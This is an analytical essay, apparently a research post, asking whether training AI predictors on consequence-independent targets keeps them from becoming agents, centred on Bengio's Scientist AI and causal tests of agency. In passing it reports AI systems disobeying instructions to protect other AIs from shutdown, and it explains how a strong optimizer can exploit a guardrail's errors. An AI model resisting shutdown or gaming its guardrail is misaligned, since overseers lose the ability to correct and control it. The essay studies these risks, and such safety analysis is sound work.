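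*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise, and the floor is so icy that the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left finds it with probability 0.30. The mouse would go left if it knew either that the cheese was now usually on the left or that the ice now sent it the wrong way most of the time. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this test, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

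An earlier proposal, *Agents and Devices* by Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), uses only a system's behavior to judge whether it is an agent. It describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an agent by the function it optimizes, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a system chooses between two announcements about each of ten banks and always picks the one that better prevents a run. A device with an arbitrary mapping would do this with a probability of 1 in 1,024, while an agent that prevents runs would do it every time. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent rises to 67% after one bank and 99.9% after all ten. Kenton and colleagues object that very few possible behaviors provide too little evidence to judge by, and that a system that is optimal by accident, like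 the rock, can pass for an agent.

In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is agentic to the extent that it achieves goals despite chance and opposition, and he measures this by the number of bits needed to specify the successful behavior. In the board game Go, roughly one move in a hundred is good and a player makes about a hundred moves, so random play would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits. The laws of physics score zero because they have no preferred outcome. Bengio wants a predictor to resemble a very good simulator of those laws.

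### The case for yes

The causal test gives the clearest argument that a consequence-independent target prevents agency. When both systems are retrained in world B instead of world A, the forecaster trained on the 1,000 old bank records still forecasts 0.10, while a reward-maximizing policy switches from "safe" to "at risk".

Kenton and colleagues say that a finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room. They count the thermostat and its designers together as an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently in that case. Likewise, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. A frozen forecaster and a frozen policy therefore get the same verdict, and the target makes a difference only when the test includes how each was trained.

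A forecaster that retrains on the results of its own forecasts is a harder case. Its forecast settles at 0.25 if each published point of risk adds 0.6 points to the actual risk, and at about 0.14 if each adds 0.3. Because it adapts to its own influence, the short definition counts it as an agent, although it only follows the run rate. The full procedure in *Discovering Agents* avoids this result with a check that cuts the link between the forecast and the depositors, then varies the run rate. A policy that aims to prevent runs then has no reason to change its announcements, because they no longer affect depositors. The forecaster's number still follows the run rate, so it was not adapting in order to have an effect.

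The result also depends on which variables the test includes, and Kenton and colleagues accept that decisions and goals exist only relative to that choice. In one common form of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. Kenton and colleagues classify the critic as a separate agent whose goal is accurate prediction. By the same reasoning, the bank forecaster and its training together form an agent that pursues a good score.

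This weakens the claim that a predictor has no goals at all. It weakens much less the claim that matters for safety, that a predictor has no goals about the world outside the score. If the score depends only on records of past events, a system that pursues it gains nothing by changing what happens to a bank.

Old records can also reflect a system's influence on people, though. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommender system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks, which reflect how people reacted to past recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the recommender would have learned a different policy, so it fails the test even though it never receives a live click during training.

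### Labels that become moves

The 2025 paper contrasts a goal-directed chess program with a classifier, but critics replied that one system can be both. If a classifier trained to label chess moves by quality is used to play whichever move gets the best label, the resulting system plays to win, though none of the classifier's parameters has changed. On this view, the agency lies in how people use the outputs, and the description "only a classifier" is a poor guide to what a system can do.

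One reply is that an agent's outputs depend on what people plan to do with them. Suppose a supervisor asks for the risk of a run after each possible announcement, and always makes the announcement with the higher number. The honest answers are 0.10 for "safe" and 0.26 for a warning. A capable system that wanted to prevent runs and knew about her habit would swap the two numbers. A predictor that matches its posterior would still report 0.10 and 0.26. Likewise, the chess classifier would give the same labels to someone who played its worst-rated moves in order to lose.

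The objection shows that a non-agentic part can belong to an agentic whole, which Bengio's group accepts. It also exposes a gap in the argument from log loss, because fixed labels and a proper score are not enough to keep goals out of the outputs if the labels themselves are judgments about what to do. A label such as "good move" already ranks actions by whether they lead to a win. If the rules of chess changed, the people or programs that write the labels would change them, and the classifier would learn a different ranking, much as the thermostat's designers would have built a different thermostat. The bank records contain only what happened, so a forecaster trained on them does not learn to rank announcements.

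### Asking for a plan

A predictor trained only on events can still provide a ranking if someone asks for one. A user might ask what a skilled supervisor determined to prevent bank runs would do next. An accurate answer would be a plan that the imagined supervisor chose for its effects. Scientist AI would output only probabilities, so it would not write the plan, but a user could propose many plans and ask how likely each is to succeed.

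Suppose a predictor could judge accurately how likely each Go move is to lead to a win. Choosing the best of 100 moves at each of 100 turns would take 10,000 questions, and the resulting play would have 664 bits of agency by Bengio's own measure. Every answer could be a correct posterior, and the goal would come from the questions, as it does with return-conditioned models.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio embraced this possibility. He said he could have communicated the idea better, because his presentations had focused on predictors without goals, while companies want agents. He now describes the predictor as a starting point. In the short term, it would serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm from other AI agents' proposed actions. Later, his group would build an agent by using the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal.

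Bengio sees over-optimization as the main danger. If developers train a policy separately and it becomes much smarter than the guardrail, it can find situations where the guardrail is wrong, as jailbreaks do. Simply searching for the highest-scoring action has the same effect. Suppose the predictor wrongly gives a perfect score to one harmful action in every 1,000 (an invented rate). Someone who picks an action at random hits such an error 0.1% of the time, while someone who takes the top-scoring action out of 1,000 hits one about 63% of the time. Bengio proposes that the system also estimate how reliable its answers are, so that it can reject questions it can't answer reliably. This would remove the errors the system can recognize, but a search for the highest score would still find the others.

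The rest of Bengio and colleagues' answer relies on the Scaffold, whose code people can audit. They would allow a search or a database lookup only if it reduces the error on the current question, and a learned component that chooses such tools would have to count success as a better fit to the training objective. These rules make the system's goal visible but not its strategy. For example, an auditor could read the one-line instruction "take the action most likely to prevent a run" and still not know which action the system will take or what side effects it will have. The safety of agentic scaffolds is outside the scope of the July paper.

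### The pressure to act

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that agents will outcompete tools, which is a reason to think that developers would turn a predictor into an agent. It argues this because people want things done and because a system that can choose its own data and experiments learns better. The supervisor's problem illustrates the second point, since a million more of the old records would leave the odds between worlds A and B even, while a single trial warning would shift them.

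Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that competitive systems must experiment by saying that the Scaffold or human researchers can run the experiments while the Predictor interprets the results. A predictor can also learn about causes without acting, because records of other people's experiments contain causal information. But it can't learn the effect of an action that nobody has tried or that resembles nothing in its data. Branwen predicts that people who own a predictor will have strong reasons to build an agent around it, which doesn't show that the predictor itself is an agent. Bengio's plans fit that prediction.

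### Human aims in human text

Bengio also objects to ordinary language models. He told 80,000 Hours that models trained to continue human text inherit human drives, including self-preservation, and pointed to reports of AI systems that disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by reward training, since it is unclear how a model would benefit from protecting another one, whereas people do protect others like themselves. These reports are suggestive at best, because the models were trained both on human text and with rewards. The experiment that added stories about well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text is clearer evidence that text alone can change a model's choices about self-preservation.

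Log loss on human text is as consequence-independent as log loss on bank records, so the target offers no protection against imitated aims.

Bengio relies instead on contextualization, which records claims separately from facts. Whenever the Predictor explains a record that someone claimed X, it also has to give a probability that X itself is true. Suppose 5% of banks are insolvent, and a certain newspaper reports insolvency for 80% of those and for 10% of the sound ones (invented figures). An imitator asked to continue the newspaper's story would write that the bank is insolvent. The Predictor, asked whether the bank is insolvent, should answer

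(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

Someone's reason for writing the story, such as a wish to see the bank fail, becomes another possible explanation to weigh.

The separation doesn't remove the ability to imitate people. Bengio and colleagues claim that a good Predictor would keep all the predictive power of a language model, and they describe how to recover it. For each possible next word, a user asks the Predictor for the probability that the text continues with any passage that starts with that word. Repeating this, and drawing each word from the stated probabilities, would rebuild an ordinary language model, along with the human aims in its text. The design changes the answer to a factual question, but a user who asks what a person would say still gets an imitation of a person.

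Factual questions also have to keep their meaning. If "X is true" gradually came to mean "informed people would say X", the Predictor would be imitating people again without anyone asking it to. Bengio said he had arguments that this drift wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. The July paper suggests checking for it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim. It also specifies that developers should train the Predictor from scratch rather than from an existing language model.

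Imitated aims may be less dangerous than this suggests. Michael Cohen, who also worked on the July paper, and Marcus Hutter defend the conclusion in their title, *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* (2025). A faithful copy of a person would have that person's limits as well as their goals. But it would also be about as much of an agent as that person, so its safety would not come from a lack of agency.

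A predictor with low loss might also contain an agent with goals of its own, whatever its training target.

### Reward training without a reward-seeker

The contrast between the two targets also assumes that reward training produces systems that seek reward. Alex Turner disputes this in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained model need not seek reward or even represent it.

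In policy-gradient training, the reward scales each update but doesn't have to be among the network's inputs. In world B, training on the supervisor's one-shot announcements produces a policy that always says "at risk", which a printed sign could also do. If depositors later began to panic at warnings, the frozen policy would keep issuing them, so Kenton and colleagues would not call it an agent either.

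Turner's argument doesn't show that reward training is harmless. A printed sign can't prevent bank runs in thousands of different situations, including new ones. The simplest thing for a policy trained to do so to learn may be a general tendency to do whatever keeps depositors calm. It might instead learn to pursue something that usually accompanied the reward, such as getting banks to follow its advice. The formula for expected return doesn't show what the policy will learn, just as the formula for log loss doesn't show whether a model has absorbed the aims of the people who wrote its training data.

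### Necessary, sufficient, or one cause among several

People who connect consequence-independence with non-agency may be making three different claims, and the arguments above affect each of them differently.

A consequence-independent target is not necessary for a finished model to be non-agentic. The policy that always warns learned from consequences and has no detectable goal. The forecaster that retrains until it reaches 0.25 has a target that moves with its own forecasts, but it never favors one outcome over another. A consequence-independent target comes closer to being necessary for a training process to be non-agentic, because a process that scores outputs by their effects will usually produce different outputs if the effects change. A developer could still reasonably insist on such a target as a precaution, since she can't inspect a large network to find out whether reward training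 has left it with a goal.

A consequence-independent target is also not sufficient to make a predictor non-agentic, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim that it is. The counterexamples are the low-temperature planner, which had a fixed target, the chess classifier, which learned from fixed labels, and language models, which learn from fixed text. However, a system doesn't choose its answers for the effects of releasing them if its target is the probability that a statement is true, neither the data nor the question treats any outcome as desirable, and training reaches the target. Scientist AI's requirements on data and training are meant to secure these conditions, but they don't limit what users do with the answers.

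The evidence best supports the view that a consequence-independent target removes one cause of agency. Krueger and colleagues' copying step made recommenders change their audiences more even though the loss stayed the same, so selection by consequences has its own effect. But pretraining text also changed models' choices in an experiment without such selection, so removing consequence signals leaves at least one other cause.

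A consequence-independent target removes one cause of agency, and the strength of that cause depends on the training. Rewarding a system for a company's share price over several years selects strongly for actions that change the world. Rewarding single answers to exam questions selects for such actions much less, and log loss on old records doesn't select for them at all. A consequence-independent target should therefore make the most difference where the alternative is long-horizon training on real outcomes.

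Nobody has measured how much of the goal-directed behavior in current systems comes from imitating humans and how much from explicitly training agents. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, expected the explicit training to be the greater worry, while Bengio said both worried him. If Wiblin is right, dropping consequence-scored training would remove most of the problem. If imitation matters as much, Scientist AI depends at least as heavily on separating claims from facts as on dropping that training, and the separation is still a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that could help: fine-tune an existing language model with their objective and relabeled data, then check whether it becomes safer and reasons better. That model would already have learned from ordinary human text, so the experiment would test whether the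 method can remove human aims. Testing whether the method can prevent a model from acquiring them would require training one from scratch.
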